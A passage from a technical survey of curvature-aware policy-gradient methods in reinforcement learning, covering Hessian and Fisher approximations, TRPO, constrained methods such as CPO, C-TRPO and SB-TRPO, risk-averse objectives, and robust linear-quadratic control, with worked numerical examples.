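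A diagonal approximation can correct for parameters measured in different units, but not for a ridge that runs at an angle to the parameter axes. Rotating the background section's ridge by 45 degrees gives a Hessian with −50.5 on the diagonal and −49.5 off it. Dividing by the diagonal rescales both parameters equally, so the condition number stays at 100. The random-sign estimate is also noisy here, since each draw returns either −100 or −1 for both diagonal entries.

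The method in *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (Sun, 2025) divides a running average of the gradient by a running average of a diagonal Hessian estimate. Sun reports up to 2.1 times better sample efficiency than first-order and Fisher-based baselines on standard control tasks, with memory proportional to $d$. Sun also states that the diagonal estimate is both unbiased and positive-definite under mild regularity assumptions. Both can hold only where the true curvature has the same sign for every parameter. In the two-action example, the curvature of the mean-variance objective has the wrong sign everywhere.

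In *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues (2024) revive a 1989 scheme that passes approximate second derivatives backward through the network, using about as much computation as a gradient. On small networks, their improved version, HesScale, was more accurate than every alternative they tried, including unbiased estimates, which can be inaccurate when their noise is large. In reinforcement learning, it optimised faster than existing methods and made training more stable when they used it to scale the step size.

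Quasi-Newton methods estimate curvature without second derivatives. After a step $s$ that changes the gradient by $y$, they adjust their matrix $B$ so that $Bs = y$. Storing the last ten pairs $(s, y)$ takes $20d$ numbers, or about 164,000 for the example network. The main obstacle is sampling noise. If each gradient has a standard error of 0.1 along a step of length 0.01, the curvature estimate from one pair has a standard error of 14. Furmston and Lever add that the update needs either a concave objective or a careful line search for $B$ to keep the right sign, and either is rarely available when optimizing a policy.

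With a trust region, $B$ need not be negative definite, because maximising $g^\top s + \frac12 s^\top Bs$ over steps of limited length has a solution even when $B$ has positive eigenvalues. Brandner and colleagues list a 2020 trust-region method by Jha, Raghunathan and Romeres among those that converge faster than first-order methods. Trust-region methods usually adjust the limit on step length by comparing predicted with observed improvement. In reinforcement learning that comparison is unreliable, and unlucky episodes can shrink the region towards zero.

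### Infinitely many parameters, and billions

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Newton Algorithm in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space*, represent the policy as a function in an infinite-dimensional space, so its Hessian cannot be written down as a matrix. They show that the cubic-regularised step is a weighted sum of kernel functions, which measure how similar two state-action pairs are, with one function for each pair in the sampled episodes. The learner therefore only has to find the weights, using conjugate gradients.

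The computation required now depends on the amount of data instead of $d$. Twenty episodes of 50 steps give a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, but 200 episodes of 100 steps give one with 400 million entries, more than the full Hessian of the example network. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method converges quadratically near a local optimum, meaning that the error is roughly squared at each step. They report faster learning and higher rewards than with first-order kernel methods and ordinary second-order methods. The objective is still the expected return, even in their toy problem of allocating financial assets, where a risk measure would be an obvious choice.

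Language models are at the other extreme. Their vocabularies exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so even K-FAC's output-side factor for the last layer would have over 10 billion entries. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, published in October 2025, compute curvature for the last layer only, and only along the step that the optimiser is about to take. If $z$ is the input to that layer, $\Delta W$ the planned change to its weights, and $u$ the difference between the chosen token's indicator vector and the model's probabilities, the predicted change in the policy is

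$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top\Delta W\,z)^2\big].$$

This requires only one number per token and no matrix. A similar formula uses the last-layer Hessian to predict the change in the objective. CAPO computes both predictions for each token's proposed update and masks out tokens whose predictions fall outside set limits. The curvature determines which tokens contribute to the update but doesn't change the direction of any token's gradient.

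The CAPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics problems with a learning rate five times the usual one and batches a twelfth of the usual size. GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer against others to the same question, collapsed under these settings, as did two other baselines. CAPO stayed stable and needed 30 times fewer generated answers on the MATH data set than GRPO with its usual cautious settings, and nine times fewer on an average of eight test benchmarks. It rejected at most about 8% of tokens early in training and under 2% afterwards. The baselines also learned faster under the aggressive settings until they collapsed, so much of the speed-up comes from the settings, which the curvature check made usable.

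The evidence for CAPO comes from the training runs, since the paper's improvement theorem gives it little support here. The theorem's bound contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite because GRPO in effect sets $\gamma = 1$.

### The methods compared

The third column assumes an exact gradient and a sufficiently small step.

| Method | Matrix approximated | Does the step improve the objective locally? | Cost in $d$ | Best reported result |
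|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-reduced cubic Newton | Hessian, through products | Yes, with accurate estimates and a large enough penalty | Memory $d$ | $\epsilon^{-3}$ episodes; beat older cubic method on CartPole |
| K-FAC (Wu and colleagues) | Fisher | Yes, with damping | Memory about $2d$, inversion about $d^{1.5}$ for square layers | Learned control from raw pixels |
| Second Gauss-Newton (Furmston and Lever) | $H_2$ | Yes, for log-concave policies and non-negative rewards | $d^2$ per sample; $d$ for the diagonal | Robot arm: 50 seconds against 300 |
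| Deterministic Gauss-Newton (Brandner and colleagues) | $M_2$ | Yes near the optimum | Memory $d^2$ | Matched Adam in half the episodes |
| Second-order actor-critic (Manivannan and Venkataraman) | $H_2$ or $H_1 + H_2$ | $H_2$: as for Furmston and Lever; $H_1 + H_2$: no | Memory $d$ | Fastest on CartPole and LunarLander |
| Diagonal (Sun) | Hessian diagonal | In expectation, under assumptions on its sign | Memory $d$ | Up to 2.1 times better sample efficiency |
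| HesScale (Elsayed and colleagues) | Hessian diagonal | Only if the signs are corrected | About one gradient | Most accurate diagonal on small networks |
| Quasi-Newton | Hessian, from past gradients | Only if $B$ keeps the right sign or a trust region limits the step | $d^2$, or $20d$ with ten pairs | Fast local convergence in theory |
| Kernel Newton (Zhang and colleagues) | Hessian over sampled pairs | Yes, with accurate estimates and a large enough penalty | Depends on the data, not $d$ | Quadratic local convergence |
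| CAPO (Melo and colleagues) | Last-layer Fisher and Hessian | Not guaranteed at $\gamma = 1$ | A fraction of the last layer | 30 times fewer answers on MATH |

### What a risk measure would change

All the experiments in this table used risk-neutral objectives, though the reactor's included penalties for breaking limits. In other work, Pachal and colleagues used one of these techniques, Hessian-vector products, for distortion riskmetrics on Humanoid, and a method called KFCPO applies another, K-FAC, to safety-constrained training.

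Hessian-vector products carry over most easily to risk-averse objectives. The additional term in the distortion Hessian is a weighted sum of outer products $S_iS_i^\top$, and multiplying one of these by a vector $v$ takes a dot product and a rescaling. The variance-reduced method, however, would lose its improved estimator, which relies on the return being a sum of rewards, each paired only with the actions before it. A variance or a tail average depends on the whole return rather than on each reward separately, so late actions can change how much an early reward matters.

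Gauss-Newton methods need a replacement for $Q$. For mean-variance, the natural choice is the expected value of $R - \lambda(R-c)^2$, which requires giving the critic the reward collected so far as an extra input. This replacement does not account for the upward term $2\lambda\,\nabla J\,\nabla J^\top$. Unlike $H_{12}$ under value consistency, this term need not vanish at a solution, so dropping it because it has the wrong sign can change the curvature there. At a stationary point of the mean-variance objective, $\nabla J$ equals $\lambda\nabla\operatorname{Var}[R]$, which is generally not zero. In the two-action example, this term is the entire Hessian, and without it the Hessian would not show that $p = 1/3$ is a minimum.

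The entropic measure $\rho$ fits better because its additional term, $\beta\,\nabla\rho\,\nabla\rho^\top$, does vanish wherever $\nabla\rho = 0$. The remaining weights are $-w/\beta$, where $w$ is the tilted weight of an episode, and a learner would have to add a constant to make them non-negative. Suppose one episode in 100 returns −10, the others return 0, and $\beta = 1$. The worst episode then has a tilted weight of about 100, while the average is 1, so the constant must be at least about 100. As in the reward-shift example, this makes the step roughly a hundredth of the natural gradient's.

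One could weight the averages in K-FAC's $A$ and $G$ towards bad episodes. The resulting matrix would measure how fast behaviour changes in those episodes, which may be useful for limiting steps, but like $F$ it could not reveal a saddle. Diagonal methods could include the mean-variance term if they didn't force every entry to have the same sign. This would take almost no extra computation, because the term's diagonal entries are $2\lambda(\partial J/\partial\theta_i)^2$.

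A cost constraint is simpler because the Lagrangian is an ordinary expected return with reward $r - \nu c$. That reward is often negative, so a method based on $H_2$ would need to shift it here too. The multiplier $\nu$ changes during training, so a running average of the Hessian would mix curvature from different objectives.

CAPO's filter would need the most care. It rejects tokens that would change the policy or the objective too much. Under a tail measure, rare bad episodes carry large weights and produce such updates, so a filter tuned for average reward could discard much of the data that a risk-averse learner needs.

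## The view that the policy's own geometry is enough

Researchers who build trust-region methods argue that the Fisher matrix $F$ is the right matrix for safe training, not just a substitute for the Hessian that is easier to compute. They reason that an update that barely changes the agent's behaviour cannot do much harm, whatever the reward or cost function. The argument began as a theorem about ordinary expected return, and several groups have since extended it to safety constraints and to some risk measures.

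### From an error bound to the TRPO step

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the expected return from $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The difference between a new policy $\pi'$ and the old one is exactly

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where the average runs over the states that $\pi'$ visits and the actions it takes there. Before the update the agent has only episodes from the old policy, so it averages over the old policy's states instead. The result is a surrogate for the true gain, written $L(\pi')$ here.

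Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, bound the surrogate's error. The surrogate correctly counts the first time the new policy picks an action that the old one would not have picked, but it ignores later disagreements. Its error therefore comes from episodes with at least two disagreements, and it grows with the square of the chance of disagreeing. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ bounds that square, which gives

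$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) \ge L(\pi') - C\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. The main argument for $F$ is that the bound holds for every reward function whose advantages stay within $\epsilon$, so a learner can know that a small enough step is safe without estimating the curvature of the reward.

Maximising the right-hand side at every update would guarantee that the policy never gets worse. But for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, $C$ is 39,600, and the steps would be tiny. Schulman and colleagues instead put a fixed limit $\delta$ on the average divergence, which allows longer steps but gives up the guarantee. With a linear model of the gain and a quadratic model of the divergence, the problem is to maximise $g^\top s$ subject to $\frac12 s^\top F s \le \delta$. Its solution is the TRPO step,

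$$s = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

This is the natural gradient, rescaled at every update so that the predicted divergence equals $\delta$. A line search then shortens the step if the measured divergence is too large. The rescaling made a difference on simulated robots, where Schulman and colleagues found that the natural gradient with a fixed multiplier never learned to hop or walk forward, while TRPO learned both. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the divergence bound to train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

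### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the same reasoning to a constrained MDP. Their method, CPO, uses one surrogate for the reward and another for the cost. Let $g_C$ be the gradient of the expected cost and $c = J_C(\pi) - b$ the current excess over the limit, which is negative when the policy is safe. CPO linearises both surrogates and solves

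$$\max_s\; g^\top s \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + g_C^\top s \le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 s^\top F s \le \delta.$$

The solution needs one multiplier for each limit, $\nu$ for the cost and $\mu$ for the divergence. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

$$s = \frac1\mu F^{-1}(g - \nu g_C).$$

So the step is a natural gradient for the reward minus $\nu$ times the cost. Substituting it back leaves a problem with two unknowns, however many parameters the policy has:

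$$\min_{\mu,\nu\ge0}\;\frac{1}{2\mu}\big(q_{RR} - 2\nu q_{RC} + \nu^2 q_{CC}\big) - \nu c + \mu\delta,$$

with $q_{RR} = g^\top F^{-1}g$, $q_{RC} = g^\top F^{-1}g_C$ and $q_{CC} = g_C^\top F^{-1}g_C$. If the plain TRPO step already respects the cost limit, then $\nu = 0$. If it does not, but some step inside the trust region does, both limits bind and

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{q_{RR} - q_{RC}^2/q_{CC}}{2\delta - c^2/q_{CC}}},\qquad \nu = \frac{q_{RC} + \mu c}{q_{CC}}.$$

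The dual in Achiam and colleagues' paper has $\delta/2$ where this one has $\delta$. Used as printed, it would produce steps that use only half of the allowed divergence. The conjugate gradient method computes the products with $F^{-1}$.

Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region can bring it back, which happens when $c > \sqrt{2\delta q_{CC}}$. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step that lowers the cost as much as the trust region allows:

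$$s = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{q_{CC}}}\;F^{-1}g_C.$$

The usual Lagrangian method can violate the constraint for many updates before its multiplier grows large enough to enforce it, whereas CPO computes its multiplier $\nu$ from scratch at every update.

For a two-parameter example, take $\delta = 0.005$, a cost limit of 25 and a current cost of 24.4, so $c = -0.6$. Let

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad g = \begin{pmatrix}8\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_C = \begin{pmatrix}20\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

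The TRPO step is $(0.04, 0.06)$. It has a predicted reward gain of 0.5 but raises the predicted cost by 0.8, to 25.2. For CPO, $q_{RR} = 25$, $q_{RC} = 40$ and $q_{CC} = 100$, which gives $\mu = 37.5$ and $\nu = 0.175$. The step becomes $(0.03, 0.08)$, with a predicted cost of 25 and a predicted reward gain of 0.48. CPO moves less than TRPO along the first parameter, which affects the cost, and uses the spare divergence to move further along the second, which seems not to. If the cost had been 27, CPO would have taken the recovery step $(-0.05, 0)$, which lowers the predicted cost by 1 and the predicted reward by 0.4.

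*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits each update into a TRPO step for the reward, followed by a projection back to the nearest policy that meets the cost limit. Distance can be measured by KL divergence or by Euclidean distance between parameters. Each measure works better on some tasks, which counts against the view that $F$ always supplies the right geometry.

### What the linear model leaves out

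Before the line search, the direction and length of the CPO step do not depend on the second derivatives of the cost. Suppose that the true cost in the example is $24.4 + 20s_1 + 50s_2^2$. The second parameter has no first-order effect on the cost, but the curvature along it is 100. The TRPO step gives a cost of 25.38 and the CPO step gives 25.32. Compared with the TRPO step, the CPO step lowers the predicted cost by 0.2 but adds 0.14 of cost that the linear model leaves out, because it moves further along $s_2$.

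CPO's line search can catch this only if the curvature shows up in the surrogate cost, which responds to changed action probabilities but assumes that the agent keeps visiting the same states. In Furmston and Lever's decomposition of the cost's Hessian, the surrogate includes $H_1 + H_2$ but omits $H_{12}$, which can be negligible or larger than the rest.

If the surrogate contains all the curvature in the example, the line search shortens the step by at least 28%, leaving a reward gain of at most 0.347. The best possible step with exact knowledge of the curvature gains only slightly more, 0.353. If the curvature comes entirely from visiting new states, the line search accepts the full step and the cost ends up at 25.32. In this example, the Hessian would be useful mainly for detecting that the step is too long.

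Achiam and colleagues cover the remaining error with a worst-case bound. If an update satisfies the surrogate constraint and the divergence limit, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le b + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The proof bounds how far the distribution of visited states can shift. It uses the average divergence over states, where Schulman and colleagues used the maximum, so it applies to the quantity that the algorithm actually limits.

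The bound is far too loose to certify a policy. The experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, which make the last term about $5{,}600\,\epsilon_C$. If cost advantages are at most 1 and every state stays within the divergence limit, $\epsilon_C$ can still be 0.14, and the bound then allows an excess of about 800. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. The violations in the experiments were much smaller than the bound allows. As a further precaution, Achiam and colleagues added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state, which leaves a safety margin below the cost limit.

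### A barrier inside the divergence

*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) argues that CPO's cost constraint acts too late, because it has no effect until a step would cross the limit. This delay and noisy cost estimates together make CPO oscillate around the limit. The paper's alternative, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance, so that a step toward the limit counts as longer the closer the policy is to the limit.

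Let $m = b - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the remaining margin and $x$ the change in cost that the surrogate predicts. C-TRPO replaces the average KL divergence with

$$\bar D_C = \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \beta\big[\phi(m-x) - \phi(m) + \phi'(m)\,x\big].$$

The function $\phi$ is convex and becomes infinitely steep as the margin approaches zero, as $-\log m$ and $m\log m$ both do. The parameter $\beta$ sets the strength of the barrier. At $x = 0$ the bracket and its slope are both zero, and its second derivative is $\phi''(m)$, so the curvature matrix for the step is

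$$F + \beta\,\phi''(m)\,g_C\,g_C^\top.$$

With $\phi = -\log m$, $\phi''(m)$ is $1/m^2$, and the quadratic model restricts each step to at most a fraction $\sqrt{2\delta/\beta}$ of the remaining margin, which is 10% for $\beta = 1$ and the example's $\delta$. The experiments used $\phi = m\log m$, for which $\phi''(m)$ is only $1/m$, so the quadratic model can allow steps that cross the limit when the margin is very small, and the line search has to reject them.

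The table compares the updates on the example before any line search. C-TRPO uses $\beta = 1$ and $\phi = m\log m$, and multiplies costs by $1-\gamma$ (here 0.01) before applying the barrier.

| Update | Step | Predicted reward gain | Predicted cost | True cost with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.040, 0.060) | 0.50 | 25.2 | 25.38 |
| TRPO, then projection | (0.030, 0.060) | 0.42 | 25.0 | 25.18 |
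| CPO | (0.030, 0.080) | 0.48 | 25.0 | 25.32 |
| C-TRPO | (0.019, 0.077) | 0.39 | 24.8 | 25.09 |

At a current cost of 15, with the same gradients, the C-TRPO step would be $(0.037, 0.062)$, almost the same as TRPO's. When the current cost is near the limit, the C-TRPO step stops short of the limit, and the remaining gap offsets most but not all of the unmodelled curvature.

The new term in the matrix is an outer product of cost gradients. It grows near the safety limit but contains no second derivatives of the cost. This omission is principled, because Milosevic and colleagues define the barrier on the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. Expected cost is linear in these shares, so all of its curvature in $\theta$ comes from how the parameters determine them.

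This curvature stops mattering as the steps become infinitely small, which is the limit where Milosevic and colleagues prove their strongest results. With exact gradients and parameters flexible enough to represent every policy, training that starts safe stays safe and converges to the best safe policy. The barrier changes the distance between policies but not the objective, so it does not shift the optimum the way an ordinary barrier penalty would.

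For steps of finite size, they prove a violation bound like CPO's but somewhat tighter, because the barrier uses up part of $\delta$, leaving less for the KL divergence. C-TRPO can therefore still become unsafe through estimation error or the curvature of the cost. When it does, it minimises only the cost until the policy's cost is well below the limit (80% of it in the experiments), then goes back to maximising the reward.

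### Reserving part of each step for safety

Recovery steps can keep an agent from learning to earn the full reward when the cost limit is zero, as it should be if any cost means a collision. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give an example with two decisions. The agent earns a reward for entering a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy enters and chooses the safe action. A policy that sometimes chooses the other action violates the zero limit, so CPO stays in recovery. The recovery steps never raise the probability of entering above its starting value, so the agent never learns to collect the full reward.

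SB-TRPO has no recovery phase. At every update, it finds the largest cost reduction possible inside the trust region, then maximises reward while requiring only a fixed fraction of that reduction. This fraction is called the safety bias, and when it is 1, SB-TRPO reduces to CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for finite MDPs and exact updates, any positive safety bias brings the cost down to its minimum. If the safety bias is also below 1, the reward converges to the highest that any minimum-cost policy can achieve.

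The practical version computes two TRPO steps, $\Delta_R$ to raise the reward and $\Delta_C$ to lower the cost, and mixes them. The weight on $\Delta_C$ is

$$w = \frac{g_C^\top\Delta_R + e}{g_C^\top\Delta_R - g_C^\top\Delta_C},$$

where $e$ is the required cost reduction. (If $\Delta_R$ alone already achieves the reduction, $w$ is zero.) In the two-parameter example with a limit of zero, $\Delta_R = (0.04, 0.06)$ raises the cost by 0.8 and $\Delta_C = (-0.05, 0)$ lowers it by 1. A safety bias of 0.7 makes $e = 0.7$ and $w = 0.83$. The mixed step is $(-0.035, 0.01)$, which lowers the predicted cost by 0.7 and the predicted reward by 0.25, compared with 0.4 for CPO's recovery step.

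However, the mixed step uses only half of the divergence that the trust region allows, and the exact solution to the same problem, $(-0.035, 0.071)$, would lose just 0.07 of reward. Wagner and colleagues chose the mixture because the exact solution is numerically fragile when $F$ is large and badly conditioned. They prove that a short enough step along the mixture lowers the cost, and that it does not lower the reward unless $\Delta_C$ conflicts with the reward gradient, as it does in this example.

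SB-TRPO also differs from CPO and C-TRPO in its goal, which is a safe policy at the end of training. It assumes that violations during training happen in simulation, where they do no harm.

### Risk as a change of reward

Nothing so far requires the objective to be an average. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2025, Milosevic and Scherf allow any differentiable function $f$ of the occupancy measure $\omega$, together with convex constraints. At each update, the learner replaces $f$ with its linear approximation, which amounts to using the reward

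$$r_k(s,a) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\omega(s,a)}$$

for that update. A trust region keeps the new policy close enough for the approximation to hold. Milosevic and Scherf argue that the shape of $f$ hardly matters to such a method, because expected return is already non-convex in the parameters of a neural network and the learner is always searching locally. They demonstrate the idea on one 5-by-5 grid and leave guarantees for parametric policies to future work.

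Bisi and colleagues had already worked out a risk-averse case. The variance of single-step rewards that they penalise, called reward volatility, is a function of the occupancy measure. If $\bar r$ is the current mean reward per step, the linear approximation of mean reward minus $\lambda$ times volatility is an ordinary objective with reward

$$r - \lambda(r-\bar r)^2.$$

For a fixed $\bar r$, the value function for this reward satisfies the usual linear Bellman equation, which expresses a state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. A critic can therefore learn this value function, and the rest of TRPO still applies. The resulting method, trust region volatility optimisation (TRVO), has the same kind of improvement bound as TRPO, with the advantage computed from the new reward. As in TRPO, the practical algorithm loses the exact guarantee. Risk aversion enters the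 update only through the gradient.

To get their improvement bound, Bisi and colleagues drop the squared bonus for changing the mean reward. In the earlier two-action example with $\lambda = 3$, the transformed reward at the worst policy, $p = 1/3$, is $-1/3$ for both actions, so the gradient is zero and TRVO does not move. Always taking the better action would raise the objective by $4/3$, all of which comes from the dropped term. No choice of $F$ helps, because any matrix multiplied by a zero gradient gives a zero step.

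Low volatility guarantees a low variance of the return, since the variance is at most the volatility divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 10,000 times the volatility. It is exact if the rewards within an episode all rise and fall together, but about 200 times too large if they are independent. But the return can have low variance even when volatility is high. Bisi and colleagues describe a loop in which a loss of 10 is always followed by a gain that exactly offsets it after discounting, so the return never varies. The volatility in that loop would still matter to a trader who must report results every day.

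They also state that other risk measures can't have a TRPO guarantee because their Bellman equations are nonlinear. This seems too pessimistic for the variance of the whole return. A critic that also receives the reward collected so far as input can learn the penalised return introduced earlier, and the dropped term is again a square with a favourable sign. CVaR is harder to handle this way because it can have a kink where no linear approximation exists.

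### Conditional risk with a threshold as an extra action

Yu and Ying (2023), in *On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods*, handle a form of CVaR by giving the agent one more decision. Their expected conditional risk measures score each step's cost, given everything that happened before it, by

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha[\text{cost}],$$

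and add up the discounted averages of these scores. Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and CVaR averages the highest costs.

Yu and Ying turn the adjustable threshold in the CVaR formula into a decision. The agent chooses the threshold $z'$ for the next step along with its action, and the state stores the threshold $z$ from the previous step. After the first step, the agent then minimises an ordinary expected total of the modified costs

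$$\tfrac{\lambda}{\alpha}(\text{cost}-z)_+ + (1-\lambda)\,\text{cost} + \gamma\lambda z'.$$

This removes the kind of false stationary point that Huang and colleagues found for other step-by-step risk measures. On the plateau of their two-armed problem, an agent that also evaluates lower thresholds can find that the safer arm is better.

The natural gradient update for this problem multiplies the probability of each choice by a factor that falls exponentially with its expected future cost. Yu and Ying add a small reward for randomness (entropy regularisation) and prove that every update improves this regularised objective and that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The method needs on the order of $\frac1\epsilon\log\frac1\epsilon$ iterations to come within $\epsilon$ of the best value of the original objective. These results assume exact evaluation and a separate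 parameter for every combination of state, threshold and choice, so they do not cover neural networks.

They add that a finer grid of thresholds adds no computational burden, but while it doesn't increase the number of iterations, it does increase the work in each one. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$, costs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives about 500 thresholds. Because a threshold appears in both the state and the action, the policy table becomes roughly 250,000 times as large. Far fewer thresholds are enough if costs take only a few values.

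The measure can also understate a lasting disaster. Suppose a breakdown occurs at the second step with probability 0.1, and every step from then on costs 1. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the measure treats the breakdown's first cost as a tail risk and counts it in full. The later costs are certain once the breakdown has happened, so the measure weights them only by the breakdown's probability of 0.1. The total is 1.71, while the CVaR of the whole discounted cost is 9.

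## Linear control, where curvature-aware updates provably preserve robustness

The safety bounds behind trust-region methods are far too loose for real policies. In linear control, the cost, its gradient and the set of safe policies all have exact formulas, so one can prove which updates stay safe. Two such updates, the natural gradient and a Gauss-Newton method, keep every policy within a robustness limit even though neither includes a constraint.

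### A cost with a robustness limit inside it

The system is $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$, where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the action and $w_t$ Gaussian noise with covariance $W$. The controller is $u_t = -Kx_t$, so the entries of the gain matrix $K$ are the policy parameters. Each step costs $c_t = x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t$, where $Q$ and $R$ are fixed weights here, not the action value and the return. The learner minimises

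$$J(K) = \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{2}{\beta T}\log\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(\frac\beta2\sum_{t<T}c_t\Big).$$

This is the entropic measure applied to costs, with $\beta/2$ in place of the earlier $\beta$.

The exponential can make $J$ infinite even when the mean cost is finite, because squared Gaussian variables have heavy enough tails. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H-infinity Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) restates a 1988 result by Glover and Doyle that $J$ is finite exactly when $K$ stabilises the system and its H-infinity norm is below $1/\sqrt\beta$. The H-infinity norm is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, with disturbance and output both measured by the square root of their total squared size. Limiting this norm also keeps the system stable when the model is somewhat wrong, and the limit becomes stricter as risk aversion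 increases.

A one-dimensional system makes this concrete. Let $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$ with noise variance 1, cost $x^2 + u^2$ and $\beta = 0.2$. With gain $k$, the largest amplification is

$$\frac{\sqrt{1+k^2}}{1-|1-k|},$$

and the limit is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.236$. Gains between 0.5 and 1.275 satisfy it. The best gain is 0.725, compared with 0.618 for the ordinary average cost.

The average cost goes to infinity at the edge of stability, so any method that keeps lowering it in small enough steps stays in the stable region. The risk-sensitive cost $J$ does not give the same guarantee, because it rises only from 2.12 at the optimum to 3.47 as $k$ falls towards 0.5, and then jumps to infinity.

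### Three updates and the matrices they remove

The cost of a controller depends on a matrix $P_K$, the solution of a Riccati equation:

$$P_K = Q + K^\top RK + (A-BK)^\top\tilde P_K(A-BK),\qquad \tilde P_K = (I-\beta P_KW)^{-1}P_K.$$

$P_K$ scores each state by the costs that follow from it, and $\tilde P_K$ inflates those costs to allow for bad luck. The objective is $J = -\frac1\beta\log\det(I-\beta P_KW)$, and its gradient is a product of two matrices:

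$$\nabla J = 2E_K\Delta_K,\qquad E_K = G_KK - B^\top\tilde P_KA,\qquad G_K = R + B^\top\tilde P_KB.$$

$E_K$ measures how far the controller's actions are from the best actions given its own future costs, and it is zero at the optimum. $G_K$ is half the second derivative of those costs with respect to the action. $\Delta_K$ is the long-run covariance of the state under the tilted distribution, which gives extra weight to high-cost runs. At $\beta = 0$ it is the ordinary covariance.

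| Update | New gain | Removed from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | $K - 2\eta E_K\Delta_K$ | Nothing |
| Natural gradient | $K - 2\eta E_K$ | $\Delta_K$ |
| Gauss-Newton | $K - 2\eta G_K^{-1}E_K$ | $\Delta_K$ and $G_K$ |

None of the three uses the full Hessian of $J$. The Gauss-Newton step is the linear counterpart of the one Brandner and colleagues use for deterministic policies, except that it weights the state covariance towards high-cost runs.

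### Why two of the updates stay inside

Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if $K$ satisfies the robustness limit, so does the next gain, provided that

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{2\|G_K\|}\ \text{ (natural gradient)},\qquad \eta \le \frac12\ \text{ (Gauss-Newton)}.$$

They call this property implicit regularisation because the algorithm behaves as if it projected each update back into the safe set, although it does not. The step-size limit for the natural gradient depends on the current gain, but the limit at the starting gain is small enough to use for the whole run.

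The proof uses the bounded real lemma, a standard result in robust control. According to the lemma, a gain $K'$ satisfies the limit if some positive definite matrix $P$ meets two conditions. The matrix $W^{-1} - \beta P$ must be positive definite, and so must the amount by which $P$ exceeds

$$Q + K'^\top RK' + (A-BK')^\top\tilde P(A-BK').$$

Such a $P$ is a certificate of robustness. The main idea is to reuse the old $P_K$ as the certificate for the new gain. For a Gauss-Newton step with $\eta = \frac12$, the excess works out as

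$$(K'-K)^\top G_K(K'-K),$$

which can never have a negative eigenvalue. It can have a zero one, so Zhang, Hu and Başar add a small positive matrix to $P_K$ to make the inequality strict. Shorter steps inherit the certificate by convexity, and a similar calculation covers the natural gradient.

The same algebra shows that $P_{K'}$ is no larger than $P_K$ in any direction, so the predicted cost does not increase from any starting state. The updates therefore converge to the global optimum, even though the problem is not convex. After $N$ updates, the average squared size of $E_K$ is at most proportional to $1/N$. Near the optimum, if noise reaches every state variable, the excess cost shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. For Gauss-Newton with $\eta = \frac12$, it shrinks quadratically.

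They add that both methods avoid suboptimal stationary points, but their example is weaker evidence than it sounds. The example has a line of stationary points. The plain gradient method could stop at any of them, while the other two methods reached the designated optimum in all 50 trials. But noise never reaches the second state variable, so every point on the line has the same cost $J$. The points differ only if that variable starts away from zero.

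### The three updates near the limit

Suppose the one-dimensional system starts at $k = 0.501$, where the amplification is 2.232, just under the limit. The formulas above give $P_K = 2.40$, $\tilde P_K = 4.63$, $G_K = 5.63$, $E_K = -1.81$ and $\Delta_K = 25.0$. In one dimension all three updates point the same way and differ only in length.

| Update | Step size $\eta$ | Gain after one step | Amplification (limit 2.236) | Steps to come within 0.001 of the optimum |
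|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.01 | 1.405 | 2.90 | Cost infinite after one step |
| Plain gradient | 0.0035 | 0.817 | 1.58 | About 100 |
| Natural gradient | 0.0888 | 0.822 | 1.57 | 6 |
| Gauss-Newton | 0.5 | 0.822 | 1.57 | 3 |

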